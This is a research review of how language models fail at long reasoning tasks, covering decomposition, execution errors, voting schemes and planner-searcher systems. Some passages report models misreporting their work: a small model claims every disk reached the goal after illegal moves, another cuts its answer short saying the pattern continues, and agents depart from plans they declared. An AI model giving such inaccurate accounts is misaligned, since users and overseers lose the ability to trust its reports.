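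The sample also gave the model a decomposition, so the gain is not clear evidence that solving subtasks was the main problem. It set out six stages, from surveying the layout to comparing the current case with earlier ones, and included a note that no maths was needed, which steered the model away from the most common wrong subtask. It also included references to alternating colours, symmetry and swapped positions, which all feature in the special rules, so some of the gain may have come from these hints.

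The token limit is the closest the paper comes to varying the amount of reasoning in one model. With the limit, o3 gained 13 points, which is some of the better evidence that long reasoning did harm in these games. The other three models gained 3 to 8 points.

With all three remedies, o3 overtook GPT-4o's 41%, but the paper reports the remedies only for reasoning models, and the same prompts might have helped GPT-4o too. The researchers also tried the combination on 20 problems from the 2024 AIME, where o3's correct answers rose from 9 (45%) to 13 (65%). The starting score is surprisingly low, since OpenAI had reported 74% on that exam for the older o1.

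### Newer models and rules they can test

Reasoning models mostly do better on other tests of induction. On the first version of ARC-AGI, a model sees a few pairs of grids and must work out how one turns into the other. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that Grok 3 Mini with reasoning scored 16.5% and Grok 3 without it scored 5.5%. Both models are from the same period as those in the games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the same version and 90.4% on its harder successor.

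*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) lets models gather their own evidence. A model might see "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis" and have to work out that the hidden category is animals. It can propose three more items at a time and is told whether they fit.

The first items come from a narrower category, such as vertebrates, so the model's first guess is usually too narrow. Proposing more vertebrates can't reveal this, because they fit both the guess and the hidden rule. A good subtask is a test that could prove the guess wrong, so the model has to try something outside it, such as an insect.

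GPT-5.2-Chat found 75% of the categories and GPT-OSS-120B found 68%, while the best conventional model, DeepSeek-V3.1, found 41%. The conventional models used 66% to 82% of their tests on items they expected to fit the category, compared with 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat. So the stronger reasoning models seem to have done better largely because they chose more useful tests.

Two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano (12%) and Qwen3.5-9B (21%), did worse than every conventional model. This adds to the doubt about the earlier comparison, in which three of the four reasoning models were small.

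Strong models still considered the wrong kinds of guesses. In 92% of the games GPT-5.2-Chat lost, at least one of its guesses was about the words themselves, such as their first letter. These guesses were significantly more common in games it lost than in games it won. But lost games last longer, which leaves more time for such guesses, so they may be partly a result of failing rather than a cause.

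For some current models, finding the rules is much harder than using them. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) contains 70 text games with hidden rules and goals. At least one person beat each game on a first attempt. Claude Opus 5 won 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18, but it won 69 when the researchers told it the rules. *Witness* (2026) found a similar effect for Opus 5 in puzzle games, where its score rose by 34.1 points to 97.8 when the prompt included the rules. Qwen3.8-27B gained only 1 point and reached 10.1, so it evidently had trouble using the rules as well.

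A model that gathers its own evidence also has to decide when it has enough. Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, tested 12 reasoning models on a card game in which a model loses one point for each extra turn and two for each wrong guess. He turned each guessed rule into code and accepted it if it gave the same results as the real rule in 100 simulated continuations of the game. This avoids penalising a model for a rule that fits just as well from that point on.

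Most of the models guessed too early. When their stated confidence in a rule was 80%, they were often right only about 20% of the time. GPT-5.2 guessed too late. It made about one wrong guess every four rounds, but after finding the right rule it waited 3.5 turns on average before committing to it.

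## Tower of Hanoi and other puzzles with a known procedure

In Tower of Hanoi and similar puzzles, the procedure is well known or researchers can put it in the prompt. A model is therefore much less likely to fail by looking for the wrong kind of rule than in the hidden-rule games, and most of its errors are in execution. Researchers can also easily lengthen the puzzles to measure how many steps a model completes before it makes a mistake.

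### How errors spread through a multiplication

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem in long multiplication, which it treats as a graph of small operations whose results feed into later ones. To multiply 47 by 36, for example, a person works out 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 3 = 141, shifts the 141 one place to get 1,410, and adds the rows to get 1,692. If either row is wrong, the total is almost always wrong too.

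The paper proves that errors become nearly certain as the multiplication grows, assuming a model has a fixed chance of getting each row wrong and always adds the rows correctly. If that chance is 2% and errors are independent, at least one row is wrong 18% of the time with 10 rows and 87% of the time with 100. Wrong rows could still add up to the right total by coincidence. When an m-digit number is multiplied by an n-digit number, the chance of this is below 10^m × 0.1^n, which is negligible once n is much larger than m.

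In each row, the model can pick the wrong digits to multiply or multiply the right ones incorrectly. The proof covers both errors, and it assumes that the error rate stays above some fixed level, however long the problem is. Checking each row would lower the rate, but the proof would still apply unless the model checked more carefully as the number of rows grew.

### Four puzzles and a sudden collapse

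Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. The best known is Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

The standard procedure splits the problem into smaller versions of itself. To move ten disks, the player moves the top nine to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the goal peg, and then moves the nine on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one.

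| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | (n + 1)^2 − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
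| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks, as in the block-stacking tests above | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks |

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and its conventional counterpart V3, and o3-mini. A program checked every move and marked an answer wrong if any move was illegal. On the smallest puzzles, the conventional models did as well as the reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but accuracy fell to zero for both types on large ones. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take at least 127 and 255 moves.

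Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also started to write shorter chains of thought, even though they were well below their length limit. This was clearest in o3-mini. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles it tended to explore wrong solutions first, and on the hardest its chains contained no correct solution.

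The number of moves in Tower of Hanoi grows so quickly with the number of disks that even a small, constant error rate per move produces a steep drop in the share of puzzles solved. A sudden collapse therefore doesn't by itself mean that a model has lost track of the procedure. The table shows this for a hypothetical model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
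|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Some of the results don't fit a constant error rate, though. Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12 disks. It also almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Its first error in River Crossing often came as early as the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. The puzzle also has no simple rule for the next move, so the model has to search for a plan as well as carry it out.

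### What happened when the prompt included the algorithm

Shojaee and colleagues then added pseudocode for solving Tower of Hanoi to the prompt, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks as before. They had expected the pseudocode to help, since following a procedure should take less work than devising one.

The models may already have known the procedure. To check this, the researchers repeated the test on Checker Jumping, which is probably less familiar, and again found no meaningful improvement. They conclude that reasoning models have a general difficulty carrying out logical steps.

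The Checker Jumping test is weak evidence for that conclusion because its pseudocode describes a search that tries each possible move in turn and backs up when it gets stuck. A model following it would still have had to explore many dead ends. The Tower of Hanoi pseudocode determines every move, so the result for that puzzle is better evidence of an execution problem.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

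The study drew several replies, mostly about Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, which *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes as the study's most discussed puzzles. The best-known reply is Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing.

Lawsen's clearest objection is that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people, so the models got a zero for failing to find a solution that doesn't exist. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those sizes. They add that most models had already failed with three pairs, which can be solved.

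The objection about output limits is less convincing. Most of the models could write up to 64,000 tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens and 12 need roughly 41,000, so the solution doesn't exceed that limit until 13 disks, which need 82,000. Lawsen's revised version acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limits and argues instead that models end their answers early. In one transcript, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

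Some answers probably did stop early, but that would not make the moves already listed wrong. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. A transcript in *BeyondBench* (2025) shows a similar failure. Qwen3-4B, a small model run with its reasoning mode off, made 22 correct moves in a seven-disk puzzle and then put a larger disk on a smaller one. It kept making illegal moves and wrote at move 63 that every disk had reached the goal, even though seven disks need at least 127 moves.

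Lawsen also asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models did so with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise accuracy figure. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are standard and probably appear in the training data. Even if a model is recalling the program, it has stated a correct decomposition, but this doesn't show that it could carry out all 32,767 moves itself.

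Shojaee and colleagues tested whether the errors come from random sampling by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely next token. Its accuracy still collapsed and was somewhat worse than before, with none of the eight-disk puzzles solved instead of 18.2%. They take this as evidence that random sampling isn't why long answers fail. But a model's most likely token can also be wrong, so small errors could still add up over a long answer.

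*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this last explanation. It tested models on the first part of a 10-disk solution, varying the number of moves required. The disks had shuffled labels, so a memorised list of moves wouldn't help. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve matched a formula in which small random errors accumulate. The match shows that accumulated errors can explain the collapse without a separate failure of reasoning, though it doesn't rule out other causes.

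### Models that err more after seeing their own errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated execution with an even simpler task, in which the model doesn't have to plan anything or recall any facts. The prompt contains a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the researchers name one or more words, and the model looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total.

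Nearly all the models got the first turn right when they answered without a chain of thought. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, so a constant error rate per turn doesn't fully explain the failures.

The decline could be due to the length of the conversation or to the mistakes in it. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by rewriting the model's earlier answers. When they made all of these correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers they inserted, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell. Larger models handled long conversations better but were no less affected by errors in them.

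When the text so far is full of mistakes, another mistake is a more likely continuation, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Deleting the earlier turns reduced the problem, while asking the model to check its answers didn't fully solve it.

Qwen3 models in reasoning mode didn't show self-conditioning, even when every previous answer was wrong, because they worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. It is therefore unclear whether self-conditioning explains the failures in Tower of Hanoi, where reasoning models also collapsed. Sinha and colleagues inserted errors only into earlier turns, but the Tower of Hanoi moves were all in one long response, so a reasoning model might still be misled by a mistake in its current chain of thought.

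They also measured how many numbers a model could add in one turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time:

| Model | Numbers added in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete more than six steps. Large differences in how many steps the reasoning models complete correspond to tiny differences in their accuracy per step. If errors are independent and the model never corrects them, a model with accuracy p on each step can complete ln s / ln p steps with success rate s. An 80% chance of completing 2,176 steps therefore requires about 99.99% accuracy per step, and 432 steps require about 99.95%.

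Addition is an easier test than Tower of Hanoi in one respect, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups, while each move in the puzzle depends on the position left by the previous one. Still, the result supports Sinha and colleagues' reading of the puzzle study. They argue that the models knew the plan, since the models followed it correctly for many moves, but failed to carry it out to the end.

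### A million moves, one at a time

If long responses are the problem, one solution is to call the model separately for each move. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* for a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and the system passed both to the next call.

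This is enough information because a simple version of the procedure alternates between two kinds of move. On every other turn, the player moves the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction. On the turns between, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Each call therefore requires very little reasoning, and its input doesn't include the mistakes or long explanations of earlier calls.

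Splitting the task isn't enough on its own, because a model that gets each move right 99.999% of the time would have only about a 0.003% chance (0.99999^1,048,575) of getting all 1,048,575 moves right. Meyerson and colleagues therefore asked the model for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was a set number of votes, k, ahead of every other.

Suppose a vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. For any series of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, there is a mirror image, with right and wrong votes swapped, that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The series that ends in the right answer contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. The chance that voting picks the right answer is therefore

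1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

With 99% accuracy, the odds in favour of the right answer are 99 to 1 for a single vote and 99^k to 1 for a lead of k. Raising the result to the power 1,048,575 gives the chance of solving the whole puzzle:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Chance of solving the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
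| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | About 1 in 96 million | 99% |

A lead of four takes about 4.1 votes per move on average, because the model is nearly always right. The lead needed grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of moves. Because the method can reduce the error rate per step as the task gets longer, the conclusion of *Faith and Fate* does not apply to it.

Voting works much better on single moves than on long sequences, since two long answers rarely match exactly. By the paper's formula, at 99% accuracy per move, voting on blocks of 1,000 moves takes more than 10,000 times as much compute as voting on individual moves.

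For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model that doesn't reason before answering, with k = 3. Its error rate was about one in a thousand, and k = 3 gives a 99.9% chance of success at exactly that rate. OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer errors but would have cost much more. The system solved the puzzle without a wrong move.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which wasn't quite true. For no obvious reason, the model had much more trouble with a few moves, one of which took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers had reduced this problem by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, apparently because the model was repeating the same reasoning without making progress.

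People had supplied both the strategy and the split into single moves. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program could also solve the puzzle, and their aim was to test reliable execution. They have begun to extend the system so that some calls to the model propose ways to split a problem and others vote on the proposals. Early results on multiplying large numbers are promising.

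### Moves that a model usually gets wrong

As in Saparov and He's logic problems, voting can't help when the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right move 40% of the time and the same wrong move the other 60%. If a move must lead by three votes to be chosen, the right move wins 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of six lowers that to 8%.

*LEAD* found that errors in Checker Jumping were concentrated in a few moves. The prompt described a few dead-end patterns and told the model to make any legal move that avoided them, so the model could choose each move by a rule instead of searching. In Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move. In Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour, it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 had similar trouble with 15 of each colour.

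In the checkers puzzle, the models usually chose a suitable move but then made a mistake writing out the new board. On the hardest moves, o4-mini tended to leave out one R from a long row of Rs, and GPT-5.2 to add an extra B. These copying errors may depend on how the puzzle is written. In Tower of Hanoi, every disk has its own number, which makes the position easier to copy, and most of the mistakes were in choosing the move. The researchers suggest numbering the checkers too, but didn't test this.

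Their remedy lets the model look ahead. The system first prompts the model for the next move several times and accepts the move if all the responses match. If they don't, it prompts the model to write out the next eight moves, starting once from the current position and once from the position before it. It discards any sequence that contradicts a move already made. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote on the current move, and voting continues until one move leads by three votes.

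Starting earlier helps because a move that is hard as the first move can be easy as part of a sequence. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier.

The table compares the look-ahead method with voting on single moves, which also required an answer to lead by three votes. Each percentage is based on 50 attempts.

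| Model | Checkers of each colour | Voting on single moves | Look-ahead method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 0% | 60% |

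The look-ahead method solved many puzzles that voting on single moves never solved, but it wasn't consistently better, as the paper claims. With 14 checkers, Qwen did better with ordinary voting, and with 15 the two methods differed by a single attempt. Difficulty also didn't rise steadily with size. Using ordinary voting, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 14 checkers, none with 15 and nearly all with 16. This makes sense if success depends mainly on whether a puzzle contains a move that the model consistently gets wrong.

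The gains also require many more tokens. For o4-mini with 13 checkers, the look-ahead method used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting. The largest puzzles for GPT-5.2 and Qwen needed a further change, because the first-round answers too often all gave the same wrong move. If a model makes the same mistake 90% of the time, 13 answers will all contain it about a quarter of the time. The researchers increased the number of first-round answers to 70, which made this much rarer.

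Combining sequences that start from different positions mattered most. Without it, o4-mini's success rate with 13 checkers fell from 76% to zero. With no lookahead beyond the current move, the rate fell to 28%. Different models had trouble with different moves, so a vote among several models might help, although the paper didn't try this.

The best subtask size therefore seems to depend on whether the model makes occasional errors, which voting removes, or makes the same mistake every time it sees a certain position.

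### Whether attention limits the number of steps

*The Deterministic Horizon* offers a different explanation for failures on long tasks. It argues that a model tracks the current state less reliably as its chain of thought grows, because its attention spreads over more text. On this account, the chance of an error rises with every step, even if the model has made no mistakes so far.

The main test is a puzzle in which a model must turn one arrangement of up to 16 items into another by swapping neighbours. Accuracy fell below 50% at 19 to 31 swaps, depending on the model. The 12 models included GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, with the reasoning models set to medium effort.

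For GPT-4o, the fitted formula starts with a 2% chance of error and adds 0.1 percentage points at each step. The table compares the formula's predictions with the measured accuracy and with the predictions from a constant 3% error rate.

| Swaps needed | Measured accuracy | Rising error rate | Constant 3% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 77% | 74% |
| 30 | 34% | 34% | 40% |
| 50 | Below 10% beyond this point | 10% | 22% |

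The rising error rate fits the results better, and a statistical test in the paper also favours it. But the researchers chose the rate's values to fit these same results, so the close match doesn't independently confirm it. The rise could also come from self-conditioning or from harder choices in longer puzzles.

The direct evidence about attention is limited. In five open-weight models, attention became more spread out as chains grew, and accuracy was lower where it was more spread out. But both change with the length of the chain, so the spreading may not cause the drop in accuracy. By the paper's estimate, the measured spreading accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors that the theory requires. The rest would have to come from weaker attention to the most relevant text, which the researchers didn't measure.

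They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 shortest-possible solutions. Its accuracy on the longer puzzles rose by only 0.9 percentage points, which they take as a sign of an architectural limit. The result is consistent with such a limit, but it comes from one small model and one training set.

Sinha and colleagues' experiment is evidence against attention as the main cause, at least for short tasks. Their largest models stayed almost perfect for 100 turns when the earlier answers were correct, so length alone did little harm. GPT-5's 2,176 additions also show that 19 to 31 steps can't be a general limit. *The Deterministic Horizon* restricts this limit to tasks that require an exact state at every step. In its swapping puzzles, the model also chooses the swaps, so some of the failures may be decomposition errors.

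The practical advice to let models pass the puzzle to an ordinary search program is less controversial. Models that could do this solved 76% to 94% of the puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, compared with 17% to 42% when they worked alone. The remaining errors came mostly from passing information to the program and back, such as mistakes in formatting or copying.

### Newer models on the same puzzles

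Newer models can handle larger puzzles, but they still fail beyond a certain size. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six reasoning models on nine kinds of puzzle, each at several levels of difficulty. The models received the rules but no worked solutions, and a program checked their answers.

All six models solved the first two levels of Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. On Checker Jumping, several models failed from the second level. GPT-5 Pro solved higher levels than the others, but the models generally failed by the fifth and sixth. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro remained reliable on River Crossing, where the others often failed from the second level onwards.

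This is clear progress on River Crossing, where most of the earlier reasoning models failed with only three pairs. The ranking of models also varied a lot between puzzles. GPT-5 Pro was the strongest model on Checker Jumping but failed at the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi, so carrying out one long procedure doesn't guarantee success with another.

Utsho and colleagues argue that the accuracy of a model that understood the procedure would decline gradually, and that a sudden collapse points to shallow pattern matching. Their formula for Tower of Hanoi weakens this argument, because it predicts a sharp collapse from a small, constant error rate. They also count an answer as a collapse if it is incomplete or the checking program can't read it. Some of these failures may therefore be the kind Lawsen described, in which a model could continue but doesn't write out every move.

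## Questions that need several look-ups

Factual questions usually take only a few steps, while Tower of Hanoi can take thousands. But a factual question doesn't come with a procedure that determines each step, as Tower of Hanoi does, so the model has to work out what the steps are. "What is the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set?" takes two look-ups, one to find that the play is set in Denmark and one to find that Denmark's capital is Copenhagen. The model can do these look-ups from memory or with a search tool.

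### Knowing both facts but missing the answer

In 2022, Press and colleagues gave the name "compositionality gap" to the share of questions that a model gets wrong even though it answers each part correctly on its own. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) gives a small example with 20 two-step questions. Qwen3-1.7B answered all 40 separate parts correctly but only 12 of the two-step questions, a gap of 40%. With different wording, it answered 14, a gap of 30%. The typical mistake was to stop at the middle fact, for example by giving "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country.

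The original measurements were on GPT-3 models. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) reports that larger versions knew more single facts, but their gap was no smaller. It concludes that the ability to reason doesn't depend on a model's size.

That conclusion hasn't held up for newer models. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) compared several of them on four tasks, including finding the birth year of a book's author and adding 100 to a number, then doubling the result.

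| Models compared | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% → 18% |

Increasing model size helped less and less, and Llama 3 did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Some of the gap may come from the prompts, which in the main tests contained ten solved examples and no instructions. The model had to infer from pairs such as *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and 1971 that it should give the year the book's author was born, as well as find the answer.

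A model that answers a question once also may not reliably know the fact. *Composition Collapse* (2026) points out that it may fail to recall the same fact inside a longer question. Suppose a model recalls any given fact 80% of the time, depending on the wording. Even if it combined facts perfectly, it would recall both facts in a two-fact question only 64% of the time, which would look like a gap of 36%.

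Other problems make the gap look too small. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" A model may have often seen her name near "United States" in training, so it could answer correctly without finding the year. They therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

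Part of the gap seems to come from timing inside the model. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier research in which models retrieved the middle fact but their later layers often didn't use it. *Composition Collapse* describes a related finding, that models start on the second fact too late. Writing down the middle fact should help with both problems, because the second look-up can then begin at the first layer.

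In self-ask prompting, which Press and colleagues proposed as a remedy, the model writes a follow-up question, such as where *Hamlet* is set, and answers it. It uses each answer to write the next question until it can answer the original one. A search engine can answer the follow-up questions instead of the model. In least-to-most prompting, by contrast, the model lists the subproblems first. According to the survey, self-ask scored a few percentage points higher than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on three sets of multi-step questions.

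### A larger planner or a larger searcher

Once a search tool supplies the facts, different models can do the planning and the searching. Cai, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Think Big, Search Small*, separated the two jobs to find out which benefits more from a stronger model. A planner splits the question into sub-questions and sends them out in up to four rounds. For each sub-question, a searcher starts with a fresh context, searches a copy of Wikipedia, and returns a short report. A third model, always Qwen3-32B, writes the final answer from the question, the sub-questions and the reports.

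The researchers tested the system on 3,869 questions from five standard sets. They first varied the planner while keeping the smallest searcher, then varied the searcher while keeping the strongest planner. They also tried the same model in both roles. The table gives the share of final answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

| Model varied | As planner, with Qwen3-1.7B searching | As searcher, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash planning | In both roles |
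|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.9% | 39.2% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.0% | 40.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 41.0% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 40.7% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.9% | 40.5% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.8% |

A stronger planner raised accuracy by 11.3 points and a stronger searcher by 2.6. Cai and colleagues conclude that decomposition is the bottleneck.

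The difference looks smaller in the last column. Replacing a 1.7-billion-parameter planner with a 14-billion-parameter one added 4.4 points, and replacing the searcher in the same way then added another 4.3. Nearly half of the planner's total gain came from the final change, from Qwen3-32B to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model from a different developer. The searcher may matter little only when the planner is very strong, perhaps because such a planner can send another request when a report is unhelpful.

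A stronger planner may also have learned more facts. If it has learned the middle fact, it can put that fact into a sub-question, and the model that writes the answer receives the sub-questions as input. Cai and colleagues removed 256 questions that the planner had answered without search, but the planner may still have learned some of the facts needed for the remaining questions.

Still, results on the individual question sets suggest that decomposition accounts for much of the gain. When another model judged the answers, the strongest planner scored 17 to 20 points above the weakest on three sets of multi-step questions, but only 7 points above it on PopQA, a set of single-fact questions.

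One of those three sets, HotpotQA, is easier than it looks. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) analyzed HotpotQA questions by hand and found that only 27% required several steps. Another 35% could be answered with a shortcut because the supplied paragraphs contained few plausible wrong answers. That shortcut probably matters less when the search covers all of Wikipedia.

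The small searcher's main weakness was stopping too early. It searched only once in 99.8% of cases, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger model, searched at least twice in 40%. Cai and colleagues trained the small model on selected successful searches from both models, including some that needed a second search. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash did the planning, the trained model searched as well as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and used 37% fewer tokens.

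### The wrong grandmother

One of the paper's examples shows how a bad plan can spoil accurate searching. The question asks for the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. The example compares two runs that both use Qwen3-1.7B as the searcher and differ only in the planner.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as planner | Qwen3-1.7B as planner |
|---|---|---|
| First sub-question | Who was Hugh's father? | Who was Hugh's mother? |
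| Searcher's report | Alexander Montgomerie | Anne Livingstone |
| Second sub-question | Who was Alexander's mother? | Who were Anne's parents? |
| Final answer | Margaret Montgomerie (correct) | Helenor Hay (wrong) |

Anne Livingstone was Hugh's mother, so the searcher answered its question correctly. The weak planner had asked about the wrong side of the family, and its second sub-question stayed on that side. Its final answer was apparently the maternal grandmother.

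This is a decomposition error without an execution error. A better searcher would have returned the same name, and checking each report against Wikipedia would have revealed no errors. To catch the mistake, someone would have to compare the sub-questions with the original question.

### Household tasks with few bad subgoals

In *Multi²*, a study of household tasks, Park and Kwon (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion. They also divided the work between a planner and an executor. One of their test environments was ALFWorld, a text simulation in which a model moves around a house and handles objects. In one task, the model has to put a credit card on a shelf. The planner's first subgoal is to retrieve the card, probably from a drawer. The executor goes to a side table, the shelf and two drawers, opens the second drawer and takes the card. The planner then gives the second subgoal, to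 move the card to the shelf.

Park and Kwon found that a wrong or poor subgoal caused 2 of 54 failed attempts on kinds of task that the system had seen in training, and 4 of 68 on new kinds. They attribute most of the other failures to the executor.

One reason for the difference is that ALFWorld leaves the planner few ways to go wrong. It has only six broad types of task, and the plan "find the object, then move it" works for many tasks. Park and Kwon had also trained their planner to imitate expert subgoals, whereas Cai and colleagues used planners without special training, on questions that could involve any relation between people, places or works.

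The executor's job is also much harder in the household tasks. A searcher can often answer a sub-question with one search, but an executor may need many commands in a fixed format to retrieve a credit card, and it can fail by picking up the wrong one of several similar objects. ALFWorld counts an attempt as a success only if the model completes the whole task, so one uncorrected mistake can make the attempt fail.

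The classification also depends on where planning ends. The subgoal "retrieve the credit card" leaves the executor to decide where to look. If it keeps looking in the wrong places, that counts as an execution failure, although a more detailed plan might have prevented it. The paper doesn't explain who or what judged the subgoals.

Finally, Cai and colleagues measured how much a better planner improved accuracy, while Park and Kwon counted the causes of failure in a system whose planner was already trained. A system can need a good planner even if that planner causes few of the remaining failures.

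Park and Kwon's other results support the view that the answer depends on the task. They trained the planner by imitation and the executor by reinforcement learning, then switched the training method for one at a time. The table shows success rates with Llama-3.1 8B, except for ScienceWorld, where scores include credit for partial progress.

| Environment | Original training | Planner's method switched | Executor's method switched |
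|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar kinds of task | 57.9% | 56.2% | 49.6% |
| ALFWorld, new kinds of task | 56.4% | 52.6% | 42.4% |
| ScienceWorld (simple experiments), familiar kinds of task | 67.6% | 57.6% | 60.5% |
| TextCraft (making items from recipes) | 35.6% | 18.0% | 22.5% |

Training the executor mattered more in ALFWorld, while training the planner mattered more in TextCraft. Choosing subgoals is a larger part of TextCraft because, to make an item, the model has to work back through two to four levels of recipes to find out which ingredients to gather first.

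### Plans that agents declare and then drop

In both of these systems, the planner passes its subtasks straight to the model that carries them out. But a single agent (a model that acts through tools) can write a plan and then do something else. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on household tasks, two sets of web tasks and software repairs.

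The agent first chose one of four ways to plan:

- A predefined plan stays fixed from start to finish.
- A sequential plan changes as results come in.
- A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals for separate workers.
- A search plan tries several candidate plans, and a model then picks the best attempt.

In the basic setup, the agent had its plan in the prompt but chose each action freely. A program checked whether the agent's actions covered all the checkable steps in the plan's order, allowing extra actions in between.

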